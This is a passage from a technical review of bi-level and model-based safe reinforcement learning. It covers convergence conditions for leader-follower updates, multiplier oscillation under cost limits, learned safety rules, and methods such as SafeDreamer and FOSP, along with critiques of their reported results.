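The figure of 10,000 counts only leader updates. If the follower's loss curves 100 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest, gradient descent may need about 460 steps to bring the follower 100 times closer to its best response. In the worst case, the 10,000 leader updates would require 4.6 million follower steps, as well as solving the linear systems for the implicit term. Starting each round from the previous response saves many of these steps.

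The term b² does not shrink with more updates, so the error of the first-order approximation persists. In the skid example, the omitted implicit term and the true hypergradient are both 2 at a speed of 1. Alternation therefore stops there, with a squared hypergradient norm of 4, the largest the bound allows.

Noise slows the leader down considerably. If each hypergradient estimate is correct on average but has variance σ², the best fixed step size gives, for large K,

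expected average of ‖∇Φ‖² ≤ 2σ·√( 2L·(Φ_start − Φ_min)/K ).

With σ = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, reaching 0.01 takes 4 million updates instead of 10,000. If each update needed a one-minute robot run, that would take more than seven years of continuous operation. Real problems are often easier than the worst case. However, the bound concerns the average over all rounds, so it does not guarantee that the last policy is good, which matters for safety.

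The constant L also depends on the follower. If f = (m/2)·y² − x·y and F = y²/2, the best response is x/m and Φ = x²/(2m²). Then L = 1/m², so making the follower's loss 100 times flatter makes L 10,000 times larger. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, as is common in neural networks, L has no bound.

### Why the follower has to be faster

The first bound relies on the follower being close to its best response whenever the leader moves. This may not be true if both learners take one small step per round, and then even the full hypergradient formula can fail.

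Let the leader's loss be F = 1.5y² − x² and the follower's f = (y − x)²/2. The best response is y = x, which makes the leader's loss x²/2, so the solution is x = 0. The hypergradient formula gives 3y − 2x. With step sizes α and β, each round makes the updates

x′ = x − α·(3y − 2x) and y′ = y + β·(x − y).

If α and β are both 0.1, x and y spiral outwards, growing about tenfold every 44 rounds. If β is 0.5 instead, the spiral shrinks by 13% per round. With α at 0.1, the spiral shrinks only if β is above about 0.22, so the follower has to be more than twice as fast as the leader. The leader gains as soon as it moves away from zero, but the penalty 3y arrives only after the follower has caught up. Similarly, a policy that speeds up can collect more predicted reward immediately, before the model has learned how much the vehicle skids at the higher speed.

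*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) expresses this requirement as a condition on the step sizes. Each player's step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the player can reach a distant solution, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. The ratio of the leader's step size to the follower's must also tend to zero. The leader then changes so slowly that, in effect, the follower has already responded each time the leader updates.

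Step sizes of k^(−0.6) for the follower and k^(−0.9) for the leader meet these conditions, but the follower becomes 100 times as fast as the leader only after about 4.6 million rounds. Practical algorithms usually keep a fixed ratio between the two step sizes instead, or give the follower many steps per round, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did. The example shows that a fixed ratio can work, but how large it must be depends on the problem. Chen and colleagues summarise Fiez and colleagues' condition as requiring the leader's rate to be at most proportional to the follower's. That version would allow equal rates, and the example diverges when the rates are equal. For their own algorithm, however, Chen and colleagues require the policy to learn much more slowly.

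Chen and colleagues take a local convergence theorem for general games from Fiez and colleagues. It applies to an equilibrium where the follower's gradient and the leader's hypergradient are both zero and Φ curves upwards in every direction. Under the conditions given earlier, players that start close enough to this equilibrium converge to it with probability 1, but for a neural network, nobody knows in advance how close they must start.

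Stronger results hold for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, every stable resting point of the leader–follower updates is an equilibrium of this kind. Fitting a model and improving a policy is not a zero-sum game, since a lower prediction error does not mean a lower return. Fiez and colleagues warn that in games that are not zero-sum, the updates may cycle or settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. Both problems arise when the leader does not update slowly enough. If the follower fully responds before each of the leader's moves, the leader descends Φ, and the updates cannot cycle because Φ keeps falling.

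Fiez and colleagues also restate a classical result on the benefit of leading. If the follower's best response is always unique, the leader's loss at the solution of the nested problem is no higher than at any equilibrium of simultaneous play. In the skid example, the leader's loss is 0.5 at the nested solution and 1 at the simultaneous equilibrium.

### Three speeds: critic, policy and simulator

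In practice, a policy-gradient method also trains a critic to estimate the action values that the policy gradient needs. The scheme of Anand and colleagues, in which the simulator leads and the policy follows, therefore has three speeds. The critic updates fastest, along with estimates of how its values depend on the policy and the simulator, followed by the policy and then the simulator. Each sequence of step sizes has an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. The ratio of the policy's step size to the critic's tends to zero, as does the ratio of the simulator's to the policy's.

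Their convergence theorem also assumes that

- for each simulator, the policy has a locally unique best response, where the matrix ∂G/∂φ is nonsingular;
- near that best response, the policy gradient pulls the policy back at least in proportion to its distance;
- rewards are bounded, the policy and simulator are smooth, and the noise has zero mean;
- the simulated and the real system both forget their starting state exponentially fast;
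- a projection keeps all parameters within bounded ranges.

The second assumption replaces strong convexity. The policy's objective may have many local maxima and minima, as long as the policy stays near one well-behaved local maximum.

Under these assumptions, the critic's error and the policy's distance from its best response tend to zero, and the simulator approaches the set of points where the gradient of the real return is zero. Partly trained policies are good enough for the simulator updates because the best response moves slowly enough for the policy to stay close to it. Suppose the policy closes 10% of the distance to its best response in every round, while each simulator update moves that best response by 0.001. The policy then stays about 0.01 behind its best response, and halving the distance the simulator moves halves this gap.

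The error in the simulator's gradient is at most proportional to this gap and the critic's error, so the gradient becomes accurate as the ratios of the step sizes shrink. Anand and colleagues also point out that the gradient of the real return is small near the end of training, so the simulator changes little and the policy needs few updates to follow it.

The published proof needs slightly stronger conditions than it lists. Step sizes of k^(−0.6), k^(−0.7) and k^(−0.8) for the critic, policy and simulator meet all the listed conditions. With these choices, the squared policy step size divided by the critic step size is k^(−0.8), but the proof bounds it by terms that shrink at least as fast as k^(−1.2). Requiring this ratio and the squared simulator step size divided by the policy step size to have finite sums appears to fix this part of the proof. Exponents of −0.6, −0.85 and −1 would meet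 this requirement.

The bounded ranges can also stop the simulated mass where the gradient is not zero. This happens if the real return keeps rising as the mass approaches the top of its permitted range. The conclusion therefore holds only if the mass converges to a value strictly inside that range.

For safety, the most revealing assumption is that the effect of the starting state fades over time. A cart that ends up permanently in either a dock or a pit violates this assumption, because its chance of reaching the pit depends on where it started. Resetting the cart after each run restores the assumption. This is easy in simulation, but in reality somebody has to lift the cart out of the pit. The theorem has no cost limit and gives no convergence rate, so it does not bound how often that would happen.

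### A penalty instead of an implicit derivative

Penalty-based bi-level reinforcement learning avoids the inverse of ∂G/∂φ. With the model as leader and the policy as follower, it solves

maximise over M and π: J(π) − ρ·[ max over π′ of J(π′, M) − J(π, M) ].

The bracketed term is the difference between the best policy's return in the model and π's return there. The algorithm trains a second policy, π′, to estimate the best return. At the maximum, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on the return, so the gradient with respect to M can treat π′ as fixed and needs only first derivatives.

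At a global solution, the bracket is at most the range of possible returns divided by ρ. If returns lie between 0 and 100, setting ρ to 1,000 keeps the policy within 0.1 of optimal in the model. A larger ρ also makes the objective steeper. When ρ dominates, L grows in proportion to it, so multiplying ρ by ten multiplies the number of steps in the bound above by about ten.

For this to work, the policy gradient must not vanish at a bad policy, but the lower level does not have to be convex. The gradient condition holds for a finite set of states if the algorithm adjusts the action probabilities directly and starts runs in every state. Any policy that no small change can improve is then optimal, even though the return is not concave in the policy. There is no such guarantee for policy networks. If the search for π′ gets stuck at a poor policy, the computed value of the bracket is too small,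 and π can seem nearly optimal when it is not.

Even a correct bracket measures only return, not cost. Two policies within 0.1 of the best return can have very different accident rates if accidents hardly affect the reward. A cost limit in the lower level addresses this, but π and π′ must then both satisfy it, which introduces multipliers and the difficulties described below.

### What neural networks do to the assumptions

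When several models fit the data equally well, the starting point can determine which one gradient descent reaches. Suppose that a model has two parameters, y₁ and y₂, and that the data determine only their sum, which should be 1. Its prediction for a ledge that the robot has never approached is y₁ − y₂. Gradient descent changes both parameters by the same amount, so this prediction keeps its initial value. From (2, 0), the model converges to (1.5, −0.5) and predicts 2. From (0, 2), it converges to (−0.5, 1.5) and predicts −2. Both final models fit the data perfectly, and the gradient of the fitting loss is zero at both.

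Rajeswaran and colleagues assume a unique best response to simplify their presentation, and the local theorem of Fiez and colleagues requires the follower's Hessian to be nonsingular near the equilibrium. Functional implicit differentiation treats the model as a function instead of a list of weights, which restores uniqueness where there are data. There are no data at the ledge, so the model's prediction there remains arbitrary.

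A nearly singular Jacobian can greatly amplify estimation errors. If the smallest curvature of the follower's loss is 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the mixed derivatives can change the estimated best response by 10 units per unit of the leader's choice. Damping of 0.1 reduces that change to about 0.1 units, but it also shrinks the true response in that direction about a hundredfold. Fixed damping therefore stabilises the leader's updates but leaves a lasting bias in the hypergradient, so the first bound guarantees only that the loop gets near a stationary point. Shrinking the damping during training would remove the bias in principle, but the instability may return.

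The convergence theorems require gradient errors that average to zero, but data from an earlier policy can cause errors that all point the same way. In the example of the machine with the loaded joint, if the controller has moved to u = 1 but the model's data still come from u = 0.9, the fitted slope is 2.62, so the predicted load is 2.62, while the real load is 3. As long as the policy keeps increasing u, the model lags behind and underestimates every new load.

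The error disappears if the policy settles and the old data leave the buffer, but the underestimated loads occur while the policy is still changing. Simulated data can also become outdated, because the model changes. Chen and colleagues criticise RAMBO for overlooking this and add a gradient mask to their own method to reduce the effect.

**A constraint that switches on and off.** Suppose the leader requests a speed x, and the follower drives at the speed y closest to x within a limit of 1. The best response is y = x below the limit and y = 1 above it, so its derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at the limit. If the leader's loss is x − 2y, the hypergradient is −1 below the limit and 1 above it. The solution is x = 1, but the hypergradient does not shrink as x approaches it. With a fixed step size, the leader keeps stepping back and forth across the solution, and measuring convergence by the size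 of the hypergradient shows no progress.

The jump occurs where the follower has just reached the limit and the multiplier is still zero. Solutions often lie at such points, because a leader that benefits from more speed raises the speed until the limit prevents further gain. Replacing the limit with a smooth penalty removes the jump but allows a small violation of the limit.

### The multiplier as a third moving part

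A cost limit adds a Lagrange multiplier λ, which must also converge for the alternation to converge. How fast λ should update depends on whether it constrains the model or the policy. In the scheme of Chen and colleagues, λ constrains the adversarial model, so its update speed lies between those of the model and the policy. If λ instead enforces a cost limit on a policy that is the leader in the bi-level problem, it should update the slowest of the three.

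The multiplier tends to oscillate because it responds to accumulated violations. Suppose that a robot's reward and cost are both equal to its speed u, and that the limit is 1. Gradient steps of size 0.1 give

u′ = u + 0.1·(1 − λ) and λ′ = λ + 0.1·(u − 1).

The solution is speed u = 1 and multiplier λ = 1. If the robot starts at u = 0.5 and λ = 1, λ falls while the robot is below the limit. By the time the speed reaches 1, λ is too low, so the robot keeps accelerating to about 1.59. λ then rises too far and the cycle repeats, with swings that grow by 37% every 63 rounds. Updating λ after u, using the new speed, stops the growth but leaves a permanent cycle.

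Updating the multiplier more slowly does not fix this example. The best response is to drive at the top speed of 2 when λ is below 1 and to stand still when λ is above 1, so a policy that adapts quickly would jump between 2 and 0. The average speed of 1 meets the limit, but the robot exceeds the limit in about half of the rounds. CMDPs have the same linear structure, so the optimal solution may be a random mixture of policies that includes one above the limit.

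Damping the swings works better. The augmented Lagrangian, which SPOWL uses, does this by replacing λ in the policy update with λ + μ·(u − 1), so the penalty weight rises as soon as the speed does. In control terms, this adds a proportional term to an integral controller. With μ = 1, the swings halve about every 15 rounds, and the highest speed falls from 1.59 to about 1.17. A reward that flattens out at high speeds, or a bonus for random actions, can also help, because the policy's best response then changes gradually with λ.

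Even with damping, the robot goes 17% over the limit before it settles. Starting λ too high would keep the robot below the limit for longer but slow its learning. In a loop with a learned model, λ also responds to the predicted cost. It can stop changing when the predicted cost equals the limit, whatever the real cost is.

### From a feasible limit to safe training

| Claim | What it needs | What it leaves open |
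|---|---|---|
| The policy and model settle | Step sizes with a finite sum, or updates that shrink by themselves | Whether they settle at a solution |
| The limit is a stationary point | Step sizes with an infinite sum and a hypergradient error that vanishes | Whether it is a good solution, and whether it meets the cost limit |
| The limit is feasible in the model | A feasible policy, and a multiplier that converges or a safety margin | Whether the real cost is also below the limit |
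| Every policy tried was safe in reality | A safe policy to start from, and a valid bound on the real risk of each new policy before it runs | Whether the policy ever becomes good at the task |

A stationary point can be infeasible, as in the certificate method when the slack is still positive. Checking the final policy in the real environment can close the gap between predicted and real cost, but it comes too late for the policies that ran earlier.

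Those earlier policies can cause most of the harm. Suppose the probability of an accident in round k is 0.01/√k, which falls at a rate typical of noisy optimisation. After 10,000 rounds, the probability is 1 in 10,000 and the policy is converging to a perfectly safe one, but the expected number of accidents over those rounds is about 2. A theorem about the limit does not bound this number, since it would still hold if the first thousand rounds had all ended in a crash.

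Safety during training therefore needs a guarantee that holds for all rounds at once. Limiting the risk in each round to 5 in a million keeps the chance of any accident in 10,000 rounds below 5%. Before each round begins, the controller must establish from the data it already has that the risk is within this limit. SOOPER's check with a reserve policy has this form, but it limits expected cost rather than the probability of an accident.

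A guarantee of safety throughout learning does not depend on convergence. A robot that alternates forever between two safe policies never converges, and one that never leaves its first safe policy may learn nothing, but both are always safe. If a physical robot collects the data, it makes sense to guarantee safety first and accept slower convergence.

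## Where these methods have been used

In most of the experiments so far, the designer knows where the unsafe region is, and the controller reads the state as a short list of numbers, as in the lane-keeping and drone tasks. Neither condition holds in many applications. An expert may recognise a dangerous run without being able to write down the rule it broke, and a robot may have little more than a camera to sense its state.

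### Learning the safety rule itself

Yifru and Baheri learn the missing numbers in a safety rule while they train the policy. They write the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. For a running robot with an unknown speed limit, the rule is

G ¬(u > u_max),

where G means "at all times", ¬ means "not", u is the robot's forward speed and u_max is the unknown limit. The designer supplies the form of the rule, and learning only fills in the constants.

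The logic also gives every run a score, called its robustness. For this rule, the robustness is the smallest value of u_max − u during the run. If the limit is 3.2, a run with a top speed of 3.0 scores 0.2, and one with a top speed of 3.5 scores −0.3. A negative score means the run broke the rule. The same idea works for rules with many parts. If a robot must stay at least 0.4 units from the centres of eight hazards, the robustness is its closest distance to any centre during the run, minus 0.4.

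The upper level chooses the constants that best separate runs labelled safe from runs labelled unsafe. It minimises

½ · (share of safe runs that the rule rejects + share of unsafe runs that it accepts).

The lower level trains a policy in a CMDP where each step that breaks the current rule has a cost of 1 and the cost limit is zero. It uses TD3-Lagrangian, a model-free method with an adjustable multiplier. The multiplier can rise but never fall, because the cost is never below zero.

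The loop starts with ten safe and ten unsafe runs. Each round fits the constants, trains a policy under the resulting rule, runs it 50 times and adds the labelled runs to the data. Training ends when at least 90% of the 50 runs are safe, or 75% in the task with eight hazards. Up to five of the final 50 runs may therefore be unsafe, or up to twelve in the eight-hazard task.

The upper objective counts misclassified runs, so it is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a run's classification changes. Yifru and Baheri therefore pass no gradient between the levels. They use Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the error for untried constants from the errors measured for those already tried, then tests the constants with the largest expected improvement.

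The problem is formulated as nested, with the best policy for the current rule appearing in the upper objective. But the algorithm minimises an error that depends only on the constants and the runs already labelled. The policy affects the rule only through the next batch of data, so in practice this scheme also alternates between updating the rule and updating the policy.

In the three simulated tasks, one robot had to circle quickly between two walls, another had to reach goals among eight hazards, and a two-legged runner had to stay within a speed limit. The comparison methods had either no safety rule or the true one. Safety was measured by the number of violations per episode at the end of training, averaged over three random seeds.

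| Task | Unknown constants | Rounds | Cost, no rule | Cost, true rule | Cost, learned rule | Return, true rule | Return, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling between walls | 2 | 9 | 390.3 | 1.41 | 8.39 | 54.9 | 57.0 |
| Goals among hazards | 16 | 17 | 48.8 | 4.9 | 24.3 | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| Running with a speed limit | 1 | 6 | 957.6 | 1.67 | 0.62 | 2,676 | 2,115 |

The learned rule prevents most violations in the first and third tasks, but only half in the task with hazards. Yifru and Baheri claim zero violations per episode in two of the three tasks, yet none of the costs they report is zero. During training they counted costs under the learned rule, and they may have done the same for the final figures, which could then miss violations of the true rule.

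The true speed limit was 3.21 and the learned one was 3.35, so a robot running steadily at 3.3 would obey the learned rule but break the true one at every step. The learned rule still classified every test run correctly, so no test run can have had a top speed between the two limits. The learned centre of one hazard was 0.6 units from the true centre. Each hazard is a disc of radius 0.4, so the learned disc covered only about a seventh of the real one.

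The walls were at −1.20 and 1.00, and the method placed them at −0.93 and 1.06. More rounds could correct the right wall, because a policy that went past 1.00 would produce runs labelled unsafe. The left wall is harder to correct, because a policy that follows the learned rule never goes beyond −0.93, so no run shows that the space there is safe. Similarly, if an environment model wrongly predicts that a door is locked, a policy that relies on the model never tries the door.

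The experiments also replaced the human expert with a program that knew the true rule. A person would have had to label 300 to 850 runs per task, and the study did not simulate the mistakes a person would sometimes make. Yifru and Baheri acknowledge the labelling burden and say that their method does not guarantee a safe policy.

### Control from camera images

A 64 × 64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, most of which have no bearing on safety. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained an environment model on compressed images, as Zhan and colleagues did. The model also predicts the reward and the cost. *SafeDreamer* builds on DreamerV3, a general-purpose method that learns from simulated sequences but has no cost limit.

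SafeDreamer alternates between updates and neither states nor solves a nested problem. It computes each update without accounting for how the others will change as a result. In each round, it fits the model to recorded sequences, improves the value estimates and the policy on 15-step simulated sequences, and adjusts the multiplier in versions that have one. The controller then collects more data.

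In their survey of learned models, Wang and colleagues distinguish planning with a model from learning in imagination, and SafeDreamer has a version of each. The planning version samples hundreds of 15-step action sequences, keeps the best, samples again around them and repeats this six times before it acts. It ranks the sequences within the cost limit by reward, but if too few meet the limit, it ranks them all by predicted cost. The other version trains a policy on simulated sequences, using an augmented Lagrangian. This policy acts faster because it doesn't run the model to choose actions, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, it can retain biases learned from the model.

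For image tasks, Huang and colleagues set the cost limit at 2 per episode. The planner scales a short plan's average predicted cost per step up to a full episode and compares the result with this limit. With 1,000 steps per episode, a 15-step plan must have a predicted cost below 0.03, so a single predicted collision rules it out. They chose a limit above zero because the learned cost predictor gives small positive values even in safe states, so a limit of zero would rule out every plan.

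After two million steps on five simulated navigation tasks, the version with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, with 94.3% lower safety cost. The version that planned earned more reward on tasks with moving obstacles. The trained policy did better at pushing a box, where the best strategy was to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box. The planner had trouble finding this strategy with short plans.

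Huang and colleagues also tried removing the part of the training loss that makes the model reconstruct its input image, and the cost then did not fall. This suggests a risk in training models only for control, because details that do not help to predict reward may still be needed to predict danger. Giving unsafe steps more weight in the model's training also seemed to help, probably because such steps are rare in the data.

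They tested the trained-policy version in three driving simulators as well.

| Simulator | What counted as unsafe | SafeDreamer cost | Comparison cost | SafeDreamer result | Comparison result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | Collision or leaving the road | 2.2 | 14.1 (PPO with a shaped reward) | Arrived on 100% of trips | Arrived on 72% of trips |
| Car-Racing | Any wheel skidding | 0.04 | 580.1 (DreamerV3) | Return of 763 | Return of 775 |
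| FormulaOne | Hitting barriers or fences | 0.43 | 56.4 (DreamerV3) | Return of 25.3 | Return of 32.2 |

The Car-Racing result is the most impressive, since the controller eliminated almost all skidding and reduced the return by less than 2%. The MetaDrive result is weaker than its arrival rate suggests. The car was tested on the same road it trained on, and it averaged about two unsafe steps per trip. It arrived on all ten test trips, but a sample that small is also compatible with a true failure rate as high as one in four.

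SafeDreamer fills its first data buffer with a random policy, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a road. Huang and colleagues leave tests on physical robots to future work.

### Fine-tuning a policy on a real arm

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar environment model but trains first on recorded data, so that the robot does not have to start from random actions. It then continues learning online. Like SafeDreamer, it alternates between updating the model and updating the policy, without solving a nested problem.

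During the first stage, a network estimates the probability q that the robot will stay safe from its current state. The policy learns to imitate recorded actions, each with a weight of

q·exp(β₁·A_r) + (1 − q)·exp(−β₂·A_c).

Here A_r and A_c measure how much more reward and cost an action brings than the policy's usual behaviour, and β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. The policy favours actions with high reward when the robot is probably safe, and actions with low cost when it is probably heading for a violation.

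For online learning, FOSP freezes this policy and trains a second one beside it, to stop performance from collapsing when online learning begins. Each policy proposes an action, and the controller chooses between them at random, favouring higher estimated reward and lower estimated cost. With the settings printed in the paper, however, this preference is weak, and the controller would choose the better proposal less than 60% of the time even if the two were as different as possible.

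In simulation, Cao and colleagues trained FOSP for a million steps on recordings and half a million online. It earned more reward than a version of SafeDreamer trained in the same way on all five tasks, and had a lower safety cost on four. FOSP still violated safety constraints while learning. On the simplest navigation task, its cost per episode rose from 1.5 to 3.4 in the first 20,000 online steps, then fell to 0.3 by 100,000.

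Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the set-up. On the same task, Cao and colleagues measured a return of 20.1 and a cost of 0.6 for the planning version of SafeDreamer. In the 2025 comparison described earlier, Latyshev and colleagues reported a return of 12.0 and a cost of 10.3 for SafeDreamer after ten times as many steps.

The results depended on which recordings were used for training. The standard data came in equal parts from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. When Cao and colleagues used only safe recordings, the model learned to predict zero cost everywhere, and the resulting policy earned high rewards but often violated the limit. With only unsafe recordings, the policy became too cautious to do the task. The method therefore needs examples of accidents, which is a safety problem on a real machine because someone has to cause them.

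For the hardware test, a person guided a seven-joint Franka arm through 200 runs, 50 of which included a collision. The arm had to reach a target without touching obstacles inside a 25 cm × 25 cm square, using a camera image and the position and orientation of its hand. After training it on these runs, Cao and colleagues tested the arm in three new situations: obstacles of a different shape, a target of a different shape, and more obstacles. They ran 20 tests of each situation at every stage. The table gives the range of results across the three situations.

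| Stage | Reached the target | Hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20–40% | 50–60% |
| During fine-tuning | 35–45% | 40–45% |
| After fine-tuning | 50–65% | 20–30% |

The improvement is large for only 40 fine-tuning steps. But the controller still hit something in a fifth or more of its tests, which is not safe in any ordinary sense, although Cao and colleagues conclude that the robot completes these tasks safely. The collision rates are also imprecise, since 4 collisions in 20 tests are compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 44%.

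The researchers describe the task as preliminary and report that results were unstable and sensitive to the learning rate. The arm did poorly when something blocked the camera's view, and they expect the method to struggle with moving obstacles.

There is little evidence from real hardware for these methods. SOOPER's race car stayed within its cost limit while it learned, but it started with a safe policy and had only one small task. FOSP shows that learning from images can work on a real robot arm, but its collision rate would be unacceptable near people.

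### Driving and buildings

Work on driving since 2025 still uses the same basic loop. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving policy on sequences from a learned model, with a limit on predicted cost. A vision-language model, which interprets images in words, also gives each state a safety score, on the grounds that a cost threshold ignores the wider driving situation. The safety rule is therefore partly learned, as in Yifru and Baheri's work, so errors in the score affect what the policy treats as safe.

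*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) passes gradients of the predicted return and cost through the learned model to the policy, while a multiplier raises the penalty for violations. The policy update can therefore account for how a small change in steering would change the predicted cost several steps later. The paper claims that this makes the policy adhere strictly to its safety constraints, but a multiplier on expected cost cannot ensure this by itself, particularly when the cost comes from simulated trajectories.

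In buildings, a safety violation usually means an uncomfortable room, although bad control can also damage equipment. Unlike methods that learn a model and a policy together, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) trains heating and cooling policies without a model and checks them afterwards. The check establishes that temperatures stay within a safe range by combining a limit on how sharply the building's temperatures can respond to a change with a limit on how sharply the policy's output can change.

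The first limit comes from recorded data, so it can be too low if the recordings miss the building's sharpest response. The slope estimated for the loaded machine has the same problem. Unlike in the joint verification framework, a failed check does not correct the policy.

Results in this field are difficult to compare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, cites one controller that cut energy use by about 12% with an effect on comfort of less than 0.5 °C. Another cut energy costs by up to 45% and kept temperatures within 1.2 °C of their targets, and a third kept the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10%. Because these comfort measures differ, the figures don't show which controller kept occupants most comfortable. The review recommends that a certified controller report violations in the same terms as its guarantee, which would be sensible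 for robots as well.

### Scale, computing time and prior knowledge

Learned image models handle much larger inputs than the certificate methods, but they provide no comparable proof. Training times are hard to compare because some studies report hours and others report steps.

| Work | Controller's input | Reported training effort | Safety while learning | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, joint verification | 2 to 6 numbers | 0.4 to 15 seconds per iteration | Shield that looks one step ahead | Simulation |
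| Wang and colleagues, soft barriers | 2 to 13 numbers | 8 hours for the cart-pole, a day each for the rocket and drone | No valid bound | Simulation |
| Yifru and Baheri | Simulated robot's state | 1 to 1.5 million steps | Needs unsafe runs as data | Simulation |
| Huang and colleagues | Mainly camera images | 2 million steps on the main image tasks, one graphics processor per controller | Starts with random actions | Simulation |
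| Cao and colleagues, arm | Image and 6 numbers | 500,000 steps on recordings, then 40 fine-tuning steps | Collisions in 40–45% of tests | Hardware |

Methods with stronger safety guarantees during learning usually require more information or components at the outset. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) lists the usual requirements: a rough model of the system, an initial set of safe states and a backup controller. The resulting guarantees hold only with high probability. Many of these methods also model the unknown dynamics with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give error bars but become slow with large datasets.

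*Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the joint problem as often intractable and, like *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, only approximates it. It uses conformal prediction to set a safety margin from the model's observed errors, so the margin does not depend on a particular type of model.

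*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) notes that most model-based work on CMDPs reduces constraint violations only empirically, and that guarantees often cover only simplified settings, such as environments with finitely many states. Its framework learns without resetting the system between runs. This is closer to how buildings and vehicles operate, since they can't return to their starting state whenever the controller makes a mistake.
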